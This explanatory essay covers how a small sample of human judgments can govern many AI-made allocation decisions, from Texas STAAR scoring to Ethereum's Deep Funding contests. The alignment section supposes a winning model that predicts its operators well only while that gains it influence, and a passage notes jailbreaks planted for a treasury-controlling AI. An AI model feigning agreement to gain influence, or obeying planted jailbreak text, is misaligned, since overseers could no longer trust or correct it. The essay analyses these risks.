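# Using AI models to extend a few human judgments to many allocation decisions

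## How a small sample of human judgments can govern many decisions

Many organisations face more decisions than people can carefully make one at a time. A foundation may want to divide money among thousands of software projects, or a government may have to choose which households get aid first. Such organisations can have people carefully judge a small number of cases and let a statistical model or an AI system decide the rest. They can use the human judgments to choose the model, train it, or determine payment for its accuracy.

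Devansh Mehta, who leads work at the Ethereum Foundation on using AI to distribute money to public goods, explains the idea with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 essays to grade but time for only 100. The teacher grades those 100, and several AI models each grade all 1,000. The model whose grades come closest to the teacher's on the 100 essays is then used to grade the whole class. The teacher is the evaluator, the person whose considered judgment the scheme tries to extend. Each careful human grade is a spot-check, and an extrapolating model is one that supplies answers for the cases no human judged.

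Schemes of this kind follow the same steps. Someone lists all the cases, draws a sample, and has evaluators judge it. Those judgments are used to choose, train or reward a model, which decides the remaining cases. Evaluators then check a fresh sample of the model's decisions. If the check goes badly, the process starts again.

Texas uses this loop to score written answers on its standardised school tests, known as STAAR. An automated engine has marked most of these answers since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the steps. Educators first agree on scores for a set of field-test answers. The agency trains the engine on field-test answers that people have scored (about 3,000, according to The Austin Chronicle). It then tests the engine on scored answers the engine has not processed, and requires it to agree with human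 scorers as often as they agree with one another. In live scoring, the engine marks every English-language answer, and people re-mark at least a quarter of them. People also score answers that the engine flags as unusual or borderline, and any human score overrides the engine's. The agency told the Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scores, the agency pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer.

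The agreement requirement is sensible, but it can miss a consistent bias. An engine might disagree with human scorers no more often than they disagree with each other, yet always mark down the same sort of essay, whereas the humans' disagreements may have no particular direction. The agency also compares the overall spread of scores, which would catch general harshness but could miss a fault that affects only a small group.

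The number of people who should judge each case is a separate choice. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways of spending a fixed budget on subjective ratings, such as whether a comment is toxic. The usual one to five raters per item was often too few, and capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten. When only the majority verdict mattered, spending the money on more items was generally better than adding raters per item.

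### Three uses of the sample

Mehta's teacher uses the sample to choose between finished models. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a Cambridge-led team that did something similar with real essays. The team had 761 psychology essays marked by human examiners, three AI systems, and many prompts for each system. It used 153 of the essays to pick the best prompt for each system, then had each system mark the full set with that prompt. The systems matched the examiners' degree class for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. Choosing the best of several candidates doesn't correct a fault they all share, and all three systems marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high. Their marks were also much closer to one another's than to the examiners'.

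The winning model's score also overstates its accuracy. Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the teacher compares them on 100 essays. Chance typically moves each score four or five points up or down, and if the models err independently, the top one will score about 79% on average. To estimate the winner's accuracy without this bias, the teacher needs spot-checks that weren't used to choose it.

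A model trained on the judgments, as in Texas, can pick up standards that no ready-made model has. But training usually needs many more examples than choosing a ready-made model does, and the trained model's fit to those examples is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. Choosing and training can both count as distillation, which means getting a cheap model to reproduce the answers of a slow and costly process of judgment. Mehta calls his own version distilled human judgment.

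The third use is to pay forecasters. The teacher could invite people, or programs, to bet on the grade she would give each essay if she read it. She then draws 100 essays, grades them, pays out on those bets and returns the stakes on the other 900. The forecasts for the 900 become their grades. Paying out according to her verdict is called resolution, as in prediction markets. Forecasters must not know in advance which essays she will draw, or they would work only on those. A one-in-ten chance of resolution cuts the expected reward for a good forecast to a tenth, so she may have to offer larger prizes to get the same effort. Secrecy about the sample also matters when choosing between models, because entrants who cannot tell which answers the evaluators have checked must do a decent job on all of them.

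### From comparisons to a common scale

Grades suit essays. They suit funding less well, because few people can say what share of a budget one software project among thousands deserves. A pairwise comparison is easier: which of these two deserves more? The difficulty is then to turn many such answers into one scale, and the standard tool is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive score and sets the chance that evaluators prefer A to B at

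P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two items' scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose evaluators compare projects A and B 30 times and pick A 20 times, then compare B and C 40 times and pick B 30 times. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, and scores of 6, 3 and 1 match them. Dividing each score by the total of 10 gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the projects' shares of the money or credit. The scores also predict that A would beat C in six out of seven comparisons, although nobody has compared them.

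Reading these scores as shares of money can be misleading, because they measure how reliably one item wins rather than how much more it deserves. If every evaluator thinks A is slightly better than B, A wins every time and the fitted ratio between them grows without limit. Some schemes therefore also ask evaluators for a multiplier, which is how many times more one item deserves than the other. If an evaluator says that A deserves twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, those two answers give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

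People rarely give consistent multipliers. The two answers above imply that A deserves six times as much as C. If the evaluator, asked directly, says four times, no set of weights fits all three answers. A common remedy is to take logarithms of the multipliers and find the weights with the smallest total squared error, which here gives about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The remaining error shows how consistent the evaluator's answers are. A thousand items form 499,500 possible pairs, but 999 well-chosen multipliers are enough to link all the items. With so few, however, the answers cannot contradict one another, and one careless answer can shift the weights of many items.

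### What a random sample can prove

Random sampling means drawing cases by chance with known probabilities, so that the sample can represent the whole. Suppose the teacher draws 100 of the model's grades at random, with each essay equally likely to be chosen, then regrades those essays and counts an error wherever the model's grade differs from hers. If she finds no errors, the model may still be wrong fairly often. With a true error rate of 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 essays is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so at 95% confidence she can rule out only error rates above about 3%. In general, when the checks find no errors, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of checks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug research, where a side effect that appears in none of n patients may still have a risk of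 up to 3/n.

If a reviewer finds 10 errors in 100 randomly chosen decisions, the true error rate is plausibly anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Finding 40 errors in 400 would narrow that to roughly 7% to 13%, so checking four times as many decisions about halves the range. A hundred random checks estimate the error rate almost as precisely for 10 million decisions as for 10,000, which is why a small sample can govern so many.

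Small samples usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 1,000 in a large collection, the teacher has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it in 100 checks, and would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. A clean sample of 100 is therefore weak evidence that there are no rare but catastrophic faults.

None of this arithmetic applies to a sample that someone picked for a reason. Texas school districts can ask for a human to rescore a test, and The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that 35% of the 5,420 tests from Dallas came back higher. Statewide, districts submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and about 28% of the submitted tests changed score. Districts have reason to submit the tests they expect to gain from, and they pay $50 for each one that does not change, so the 28% is not an error rate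 for all tests. Dividing the roughly 6,200 changed scores by 3 million, which gives 0.2%, does not produce one either, because districts did not submit the rest. The rules also forbid lowering a score on appeal, so the changed scores leave out errors in the student's favour.

Dallas appealed the scores of roughly 450 third-grade tests, and 85% of them rose, which was worth looking into. A hand-picked sample like this can locate a fault quite well, but it can't show how common the fault is. Rescoring also doesn't establish which score was correct. As Chief Justice Scott Brister observed when ruling for the state in a lawsuit brought by several districts, it shows only whether the engine and a human agreed.

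### Random against targeted samples

Organisers training a model often have good reason to use active learning instead of random sampling. In active learning, the model, or a rule that uses its output, chooses which cases humans should judge next, usually those where the model is least certain. Suppose the essays are already ranked from worst to best and the model has to learn only the pass mark. The teacher grades the middle essay, sees which half contains the boundary, grades the middle of that half, and so on. Ten grades locate the boundary among 1,000 essays, whereas ten random grades would typically leave well over a hundred essays in doubt. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* reports that, for this idealised sort of problem, the error shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ with n targeted labels and like 1/n with random ones. The advantage is usually smaller in real problems, which are messier.

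A sample weighted toward borderline essays no longer resembles the whole. Suppose the model misgrades 60 of the 200 borderline essays and 40 of the 800 clear ones, for a true error rate of 10%. If the teacher checks 80 borderline essays and 20 clear ones, drawn at random within each group, the expected result is 24 errors among the borderline essays and 1 among the clear ones. The sample's error rate is then 25%, two and a half times the true rate.

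She can correct the estimate if she knows each essay's chance of selection. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) gives the usual correction, which weights each case by the inverse of that chance, along with a warning that the weights add variance. A borderline essay had a chance of 80 in 200 and so stands for 2.5 essays, while a clear one had a chance of 20 in 800 and stands for 40. The corrected count is 24 × 2.5 + 1 × 40, or 100 errors in 1,000, which matches the true number. But the 40 errors estimated for the clear essays all come from one error in the sample. If she had found none there, the estimate would have been 6%, and if she had found two, 14%.

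Weighting cannot correct a sample if some cases had no chance of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that their corrected estimates are unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection. An easy way to ensure this, they suggest, is to pick cases at random some of the time and follow the targeting rule otherwise. They also found that correcting for the skew towards informative cases during training helped simple models such as linear regression but could harm neural networks, because the skew could improve their learning.

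Sampling uncertain cases more often can give a less precise estimate than sampling at random. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) studied methods that use audited cases to correct a model's average, and tested them on a survey about approval of a presidential candidate. They deliberately trained the model on little data so that its uncertainty scores would be unreliable. Targeted sampling then gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling, because some cases with large errors had only a tiny chance of selection. Their remedy blends the targeted and uniform selection probabilities, and stays closer to uniform when the uncertainty scores look unreliable.

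### Five sources of drift

Drift is any difference between the model's decisions and what the evaluators would decide on reflection, whether it is present from the start or grows over time. The evaluators' judgments may be noisy or unstable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and on controversial cases about 10 to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual one. The sample may also be unrepresentative, and a larger sample does not necessarily fix this. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a Facebook survey that drew about 250,000 responses a week and still overestimated first-dose Covid vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points. The world may change after the evaluators have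 finished, so that a model that matches their judgments of last year's essays has to mark essays on questions and subjects that nobody judged. People may game the model once they know what it rewards. In a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) found that disclosing the decision rule cut the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. Optimising a model against an imperfect copy of human judgment also pushes it towards whatever the copy overrates. The AI markers in the Cambridge study gave extra credit for length and complex sentences, so a program trained to score well with them would probably learn to write long essays in complex sentences.

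## The Deep Funding contest, in which a jury chooses between models

Mehta's scheme comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger and runs programs on it. In a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, Buterin proposed what he called distilled human judgment. As with the teacher's essays, a jury judges a small sample, perhaps 100 questions out of a million, and its verdicts are used to choose between complete lists of answers. Anyone may submit a list, produced by an AI or by any other means, and the final answers may come from a mixture of lists.

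Buterin also considered putting a single AI in charge. A group could write its wishes into a model's instructions and give it control of the treasury, and he expected that to be good enough for many purposes. But he thought it a poor way to govern an institution that has to last. He believed the rules of such an institution should not favour particular people or outcomes, and should be public, simple and seldom changed. A language model meets none of these requirements, because its training leaves it with preferences that nobody chose, people can't interpret its workings even when they can download it, it is very complicated, and it needs replacing every few months. He preferred simple, fixed rules under which AIs compete, much as firms compete under property law.

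A single AI is also easier to manipulate. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports Buterin's September 2025 warning that if one AI hands out the money, people will plant jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) wherever it might read them. In an open contest, a model that is tricked can lose to one that isn't, provided the jury looks at the project concerned. This protection weakens if most competitors rely on the same few language models, which may share faults, as the Cambridge essay markers did.

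### How credit flows through the graph

Deep Funding applies the idea to the free software behind Ethereum. Its *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* describes a graph with Ethereum at the top, 34 core repositories (online stores of projects' code) below it, and more than 5,000 other packages that those repositories use. Competitors had to divide the credit for Ethereum among the 34 repositories, decide how much each should keep for its own work, and divide the rest among the packages it depends on. This required about 15,000 weights. Jurors would spot-check random pairs of projects by saying which had been more valuable to Ethereum's success, and how many times more.

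A project's originality score is the share of its funding that it keeps. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, suggests that the Brave browser might keep only 0.2, because it is built on Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might keep 0.8. The rest is divided among the project's dependencies according to their weights, which add up to 1.

Buterin illustrated the arithmetic with a simulated round that divided credit for the ideas behind Ethereum. Libertarian minarchism and anarchism, which he treated as one item, influenced Ethereum by two routes. The cypherpunk movement received 20.5% of the credit and passed on 60% of it, of which the libertarians got 17.3%. Bitcoin's monetary philosophy received 19.5% and passed on 64.8%, of which they got 20.1%. Their total is the product along each route, added together:

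0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201

This comes to just over 4.66%, so they would receive $4.66 of a $100 donation. Errors multiply along a route in the same way. If all three numbers on a route are 20% too high, the payment along it is 73% too high, although a juror checking any one of the numbers might think it close enough.

### Scoring two lists by hand

The scoring rule compares ratios. If a juror says that A deserves m times as much as B, and a competitor's list gives them weights a and b, the penalty is

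(ln(a/b) − ln m)²

and the list with the lowest total penalty fits the jury best. Suppose jurors give the same three inconsistent answers as the evaluator in the earlier example, listed in the table below. One competitor submits weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a rival submits 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Jurors' answer | Ratio in first list | Penalty | Ratio in second list | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
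| A deserves 2 times B | 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.03 |
| B deserves 3 times C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| A deserves 4 times C | 6 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 0.16 | | 0.73 |

The first list fits much better than the second, but a mixture fits better than either. Taking 78% of the first and 22% of the second gives weights of about 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12, and a total penalty of 0.07. Buterin proposed using the best-fitting mixture as the final answer and splitting the prize in the same proportions, so these competitors would receive 78% and 22% of it. The proportions must add up to 1, and none may be negative, because subtracting one competitor's list from another's could leave some projects with negative weights.

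Splitting the prize this way means that two copies of the same list together earn only what one would have. Competitors can still submit several different lists in the hope that one fits. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that competitors had an incentive to do this, and give it as a reason for moving to a prediction market.

Because the scoring uses logarithms, a list that gives a project half its proper share receives the same penalty whether that project deserves a fifth of the budget or a ten-thousandth. Most of the money goes to a few projects at the top, and the organisers have since said they want more judgments about those projects.

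### The trial of late 2025

The first round to distribute money was far smaller than planned. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that expert jurors made 700 comparisons between 45 repositories and competitors submitted 30 entries. It says the organisers divided the money according to the winning entry alone. Other sources give different numbers of comparisons. The public file has 628 rows, of which competitors could see 407 during the contest, and the organisers kept some more in reserve. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of a later voting tool, puts the first phase at about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over nine months. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) counts 611 from 51 jurors, but its figure covers the winter and spring of 2025 and includes comparisons between dependencies.

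Whichever count is right, this was a weak test of extrapolation. Dividing money among 45 repositories takes only 44 independent numbers, and the jury had supplied several hundred judgments. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, David Gasquez counted 321 different pairs among the 407 open comparisons, about a third of all possible pairs. The organisers could have skipped the contest and fitted weights directly to the jury's answers, and Gasquez asks in his notes, *Deep Funding*, why they didn't.

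Several competitors did roughly that. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, used no outside information and searched for the 45 weights with the smallest average penalty on 374 open comparisons. The minimum was 4.22, which means the weights typically missed by a factor of about eight. Since no other weights could have fitted those answers better, the misses came from jurors contradicting one another, or themselves, about how much more one project deserves than another.

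The formula for turning answers into weights also mattered a good deal. duemelin's fit gave about 17% of the credit to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the design documents for changes to the network. According to Gasquez's notes, the same repository got 30% in the pilot under Huber loss, a rule that penalises very large misses less severely than squaring does, and jurors thought some of the resulting weights were unreasonable. The choice of formula, which no juror made, may have nearly doubled the repository's share, though the two fits may not have used exactly the same answers.

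### Language models that did without the jury's data

Gasquez's own entry held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jury's data, which raises the question of what the jury was for. He gave nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude, tools for searching the web and asked them which of two repositories had contributed more to Ethereum. He turned the resulting 612 comparisons into weights with the same formula the contest applied to the jurors' comparisons. When he added the jury's comparisons, the score didn't improve.

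Gasquez also found that the plain fit to the jury's answers would have earned a top-three place, so those answers contained about as much usable information as nine language models did. Perhaps the two sources carried the same information, since jurors and models could both draw on these projects' reputations. Or both may have come close to the best score that such noisy answers allow, which would leave little to gain from combining them. The leaderboard doesn't show which explanation is right.

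The jury's answers also made the leaderboard possible. Before the contest, nobody could have known that the language models' list deserved more trust than a ranking by GitHub stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects they like. A jury can be useful for testing models even if the models learn little from its answers, and Buterin gave it mainly that job.

It is less clear how well the models would do on other projects. Gasquez (2025), in *Ranking with Agents*, had earlier tested his comparison tool by ranking ten Wikipedia articles by popularity, scored on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A team of three small models scored 0.20 and a team of ten leading ones 0.12, while OpenAI's o3 working alone scored 0.33. A random order of ten articles scores 0.20 or better about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the models could rank the articles.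 Models' training data includes a great deal about Ethereum's 45 best-known repositories. They may do as poorly on the thousands of obscure packages further down the graph as they did on the Wikipedia articles, and the trial didn't include those packages.

In the next contest, in 2026, the organisers widened the set to 98 repositories. The jury's weights could not have been reproduced by the plausible formula of giving software more credit the more other software depends on it. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, i-anasop tested this formula with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links, and found a correlation of −0.13 between a repository's centrality in the dependency graph and its weight from the jury. Jurors gave the most credit to the programs that run the network and to its specifications, which other repositories rarely import, and only moderate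 credit to a cryptographic library called blst, which has 26 dependents.

i-anasop concluded that centrality measures the opposite of importance. That goes too far, because a correlation of −0.13 across 98 items could easily be chance. It is still good evidence against a strong positive relationship, so anyone who had paid projects by centrality would have ended up a long way from the jury.

Something similar happened with originality scores. A competitor whose forum post is titled *it says i cant embed media in my post* found almost no correlation between those scores and a repository's stars, age or size. The organisers' baseline scores centred on 0.51, and the jury's on about 0.77. A typical project would therefore pass on nearly half its money under the baseline, but less than a quarter under the jury's scores.

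### Predicting $1.5 million in grants

In the 2025 trial, competitors had already seen most of the jury's answers when they submitted. In an earlier contest, competitors predicted each project's share of an upcoming grant round worth $1.5 million, run by Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. They had 36 hours, from the close of applications to the opening of the round. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, there were 11 valid entries. Gasquez won with an error of 0.016 (the square root of the average squared miss), the runners-up had 0.0173 and 0.018, and the last entry had 0.034. Guessing would have given about 0.04.

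The result is respectable, although guessing is a weak baseline. The previous year's results would have been a stronger one, because many of the projects had raised money before and the winning models relied on past numbers of contributors and past amounts per contributor. The models were also predicting the outcome of a round that depended on community donations, so a low error shows that the outcome was predictable, but not whether a careful evaluator would have approved of it.

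The organisers hope to use such forecasts to check the round. If a project receives far more than the models predicted, someone should look for fake accounts, and if the fraud is widespread, the organisers could pay out according to the winning model instead. They also suggest that the models might correct the vote, for instance when a project is popular but ineffective. This is optimistic, because a model trained on earlier votes has also learned to reward popularity.

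### Choosing the best of thirty

Picking a winner from many entries flatters the winner, as with the teacher who compares twenty equally good models. There is a simple way to put a limit on how much. Suppose competitors submit 30 fixed lists, and the organisers record how often each one favours a different project from the juror. For one list and n independent random comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives at most a 2exp(−2nε²) chance that the measured rate of disagreement is off by more than ε. The chance that any of the 30 is off by that much is at most 30 times larger. Setting it to 5% and solving gives

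ε = √( ln(2 × 30 / 0.05) / 2n )

With 600 comparisons, ε is about 8 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 19. If the winner disagrees with jurors on 25% of 600 comparisons, its true disagreement rate is therefore between about 17% and 33%. The winner could also be up to 15 points worse than the best entry, if chance made the winner look better than it is and the best entry look worse. Having 3,000 lists instead of 30 would increase ε at 600 comparisons only from 8 points to 10.

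The trial's final ranking depended on the comparisons that competitors hadn't seen. They had seen 407 of the 628 in the public file, which leaves 221 and a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin is a cautious bound, so the usual error would be smaller. But a few dozen jurors gave all these answers about the same 45 repositories, so the 221 comparisons carry less information than 221 independent ones would. The contest also ranked entries by squared log-ratios, which have no upper limit, so one extreme multiplier can outweigh many ordinary answers.

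The bound also assumes that competitors fix their lists in advance, but on a public leaderboard they revise them in response to their scores. One entrant in the 2026 contest, writing in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, scored the repositories by hand and then adjusted a single setting that controls how unequal the weights are. Each step towards inequality improved the public score. Solidity alone had reached about 37% of all the credit, and the entrant planned to continue. Someone who submits fifty versions and keeps the best should be counted as entering fifty lists, even if the official count is lower.

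Hidden comparisons are the usual protection against overfitting, and in the trial they revealed at least one case. kwachunling reached the provisional top ten with a neural network, earned nothing on the hidden set, and concluded that the model had overfitted. But Omniacs.DAO, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, deliberately overfitted the public leaderboard and still finished sixth in the final ranking. Much the same jurors supplied both sets of answers, so a list tuned to their tastes on one set will often suit them on the other.

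### Whether predicting the operator is a form of alignment

Mehta extends the method to AI alignment. He uses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He imagines a company where executives make some of the decisions and competing models answer all of them. Only the models that best predict the executives' decisions get to make the rest, and a model that stops predicting well loses its influence.

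Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, but a contest shows only its answers. This gap is fairly harmless for Deep Funding because a list of 45 weights can't do anything after its author submits it. If the weights are good, the motives behind them hardly matter. The gap matters more when an organisation keeps a winning model and gives it new decisions, because the model might predict its operators' judgments well only while doing so gains it influence.

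The reviewers who judged the competitors' write-ups disagreed about whether the models should make good judgments about software or predict what the jurors would say. One competitor, Allan Niemerg, had a language model play each individual juror. On Mehta's account this is exactly right, but one reviewer called it gaming the system, because the goal was to work out what the repositories deserved. Another reviewer faulted a different entrant for trying to do better than the jurors when the purpose was to mimic them. The two goals conflict wherever the jurors are wrong, and in those cases the scoring rule always rewards matching the jurors.

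The claim also depends on everyone accepting the same operators. Live Bitcoin News' *vitalik backs gitcoin deep funding after gg23 challenge win* reports that Buterin praised Deep Funding in 2026 for rewarding merit and preserving human agency, but thought its design relied on broad agreement to put money into a single mechanism. He didn't think that suited the current state of crypto governance.

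The more practical objection is that a model may agree with the jury on the sampled questions but not on the others. Mehta replies that competitors don't know which questions the jury has answered. This stops them from working only on those questions, and if the sample is random, a model's overall rate of agreement should be roughly the same on the rest.

His reply is much less reassuring about a few dishonest answers. If the jury makes 600 random comparisons, about as many as in the trial, on the full graph of 15,000 weights, those comparisons involve at most 1,200 weights, or 8% of the total. A competitor who inflates the weight of one friendly project, without knowing which comparisons were sampled, therefore has at least a 92% chance that no juror looks at it. If a juror does, the result is a single bad answer among 600.

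The secrecy is also incomplete, because anyone can test whether the public score depends on a given project. They can raise that project's weight, shrink the others in proportion and resubmit. The ratios among the other projects stay the same, so under the log-ratio rule, if the public score doesn't change, no comparison behind the leaderboard involves that project. In the 2026 contest, one competitor in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* could tell which repositories were not being scored, though jurors might still cover them before the final ranking.

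Random sampling also cannot test a model on questions that were never on the list. After the trial, the organisers had the winning model choose 80 of 201 new repositories for the next round, then removed 27 by hand for failing the entry rules. The jury had tested that model on how to divide credit among 45 established projects, so the trial offers little evidence of how well it judged whether unfamiliar projects deserved a place at all. Two or three jurors could have checked this with little effort by reading a random sample of the 121 repositories the model rejected.

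Buterin anticipated part of this problem in his essay. He expected people to produce work designed to fool the models, such as large amounts of impressive-looking but useless code, which a juror would see through but a model might not. He therefore suggested letting anyone challenge a suspicious case, which the jury must then judge. The challenger earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it doesn't. Because challenged cases go to the jury, model builders have a reason to catch such tricks themselves.

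The reward and penalty determine which challenges people bring. With a reward of $100 and a penalty of $300, a challenge pays on average only if the challenger is more than 75% sure of winning. A high penalty saves the jury time but discourages people from reporting doubtful cases, where the jury's opinion would be most useful. The reward also has to stay below the cost of producing convincing junk, or people will plant junk and collect the reward for reporting it.

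The procedure can make a competitor who inflates one weight far more likely to be caught, since a single suspicious rival can make sure that the jury checks it. But somebody has to notice the inflated weight, and one on an obscure package may attract no attention. The organisers would also have to leave flagged cases out of any estimate of how often a model is wrong, for the same reason that the Texas appeals could not be used to estimate an error rate.

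## How reliable the Deep Funding jury was

Deep Funding's challenges, scores and prizes all depend on the jury's answers. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons, 402 between Ethereum's core projects and 209 between the packages those projects depend on. Exactly two jurors compared each of 60 pairs of core projects, and they picked the same winner in 63% of them. The packages were more varied, and the two jurors agreed on 89% of the 28 such pairs.

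Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. With only 60 pairs, the true agreement rate for core projects could be anywhere from about 51%, barely better than chance, to 74%. The range for the packages is about 73% to 96%. Allan Niemerg, the competitor who had a language model play each juror, later took over collecting the jury's data. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he reports that jurors in the trial disagreed about the winner 40% of the time, which is similar to the rate for core projects.

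These rates give a rough idea of how far to trust a single juror. Suppose each pair has an answer that most of the jury would give, and each juror independently gives it with probability q. Two jurors agree if both give that answer or both give the other one:

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 63% implies that q is about 0.76, and agreement of 89% implies about 0.94. On core projects, then, roughly one answer in four would differ from the jury's majority view. A vote among three jurors would match that view about 85% of the time, and a vote among five about 90%. The contest seldom had that many jurors for a pair, and Gasquez found that 252 of the 321 pairs open to competitors had only one juror each.

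The 89% is less impressive than it looks because many of the package comparisons were too easy. Niemerg thought it absurd, for example, to compare a formatting package with a library critical to consensus, the process by which the network's computers agree on the ledger. The hard comparisons between core projects affect the final payments more, because the split between those projects determines how much money reaches the packages below them.

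Even well-chosen jurors can disagree often on hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that subject-matter experts labelling texts agreed with one another 93% of the time where language models also agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Deep Funding could send the pairs on which models disagree to several jurors and the rest to one.

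More jurors would reduce the effect of carelessness, but not of differences in values. Someone who cares most about the network's security and someone who cares most about attracting programmers may never agree on which of two projects matters more. Jurors would probably also change some of their own answers if asked again a week later, like the people who changed their answers about kidney patients.

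The designers had disagreed about how long jurors should spend on each pair, suggesting anything from five seconds to ten minutes. The median was 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for packages. When two jurors judged the same pair of core projects, the slower one seldom gave a very different answer, and any difference seemed random. For packages, the slower juror usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely chose a different winner. This is weak evidence for telling jurors to hurry. The times are the gaps between consecutive votes, so they include typing. Jurors were also not randomly assigned to think for a short or a long time, and they may have spent longer on the pairs they found harder.

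### Why a stated 5 became 1.8

The jurors' median multiplier in the trial was 5. When Niemerg reconciled all the comparisons into one set of weights, the median ratio between projects was 1.8. He concluded that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of about three. He thought they seemed drawn to large numbers and had no reference point for a reasonable multiplier.

Exaggeration is probably only part of the explanation, because disagreement about the winner shrinks the fitted ratio even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose ten jurors compare A and B. Six say that A deserves five times as much as B, and four say the reverse. Averaging the logarithms puts A ahead by a factor of 5^0.2, or about 1.4, although every juror gave a multiplier of 5. If jurors side with the majority three times in four, which is roughly what the agreement rate implies, disagreement alone would shrink multipliers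 of 5 to about 2.2. Most of the fall from 5 to 1.8 could therefore come from disagreement.

There is other evidence that the multipliers are unreliable. Gasquez found jurors whose multipliers were inconsistent with one another, although none preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The lack of such cycles is only weak evidence of consistency, because the median juror made just 12 comparisons. A juror who compares 12 random pairs from 45 projects has about a 2% chance of comparing every pair within at least one group of three, which is necessary for such a cycle to appear.

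### When one juror moves the money

One juror said that Solidity was 999 times more valuable than Remix, an online editor for writing Ethereum programs. When all the answers were reconciled, that comparison helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. Niemerg points out that nobody can tell whether the juror wanted this, because the voting app didn't show how an answer would affect the weights.

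Gasquez measured this kind of influence by removing one juror at a time and refitting the weights with the contest's formula. Removing the most influential juror, who made 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the weights by about 34% on average. A project due to receive $10,000 could have gained or lost a few thousand dollars depending on whether that one person took part. Removing the next most influential juror, who made 23 comparisons, changed the weights by only about 5%. The first juror had more influence because their multipliers were so extreme.

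Squared error gives extreme answers this power, because the pull of an answer on the weights grows in proportion to its distance from them. Huber loss puts a ceiling on the pull. Write u for the miss, ln(a/b) − ln m, and δ for the size at which a miss starts to count as large. The formula, as Umer Farooq gives it in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, is then

½u² if |u| ≤ δ

δ(|u| − ½δ) if |u| > δ

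For misses up to δ, this is ordinary squared error. Beyond δ the penalty grows linearly, so moving the weights slightly closer to an extreme answer reduces the penalty no more than moving them the same amount closer to a moderately large one.

Suppose four jurors say that A deserves twice as much as B, and a fifth says 999 times as much. Squared error gives a fitted ratio of 6.9, which is far from what any of the five said. Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 2.6, and would give the same ratio if the fifth juror had said 10 instead of 999.

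Huber loss limits the influence of each extreme answer, not of each juror, so a juror who gives 17 extreme answers still influences the weights 17 times. It also can't limit an extreme answer without other answers to compare it against. If only one comparison links a project to all the others, the weights can match that answer exactly, leaving no error to limit.

The organisers could drop the multiplier and ask only which project is more valuable. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they kept it because they feared that money would otherwise spread too evenly, which would reward people for splitting one project into several repositories. They were open to trying a version without it. Some compromise seems sensible, since jurors are evidently better at choosing the more valuable project than at estimating how much more valuable it is. Gasquez built one version of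 his 2026 entry to give more weight to the jurors' choices than to their multipliers.

### Verdict and the search for jurors

Niemerg built a new voting tool, Verdict, between October and December 2025. Jurors first choose the three projects they consider most valuable, receive seven others at random, and then compare pairs. Beside each pair they see AI-written summaries of both projects and an AI recommendation with a winner, a multiplier and a short explanation. For packages, a project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) see a table with the weights already filled in and change the ones they disagree with.

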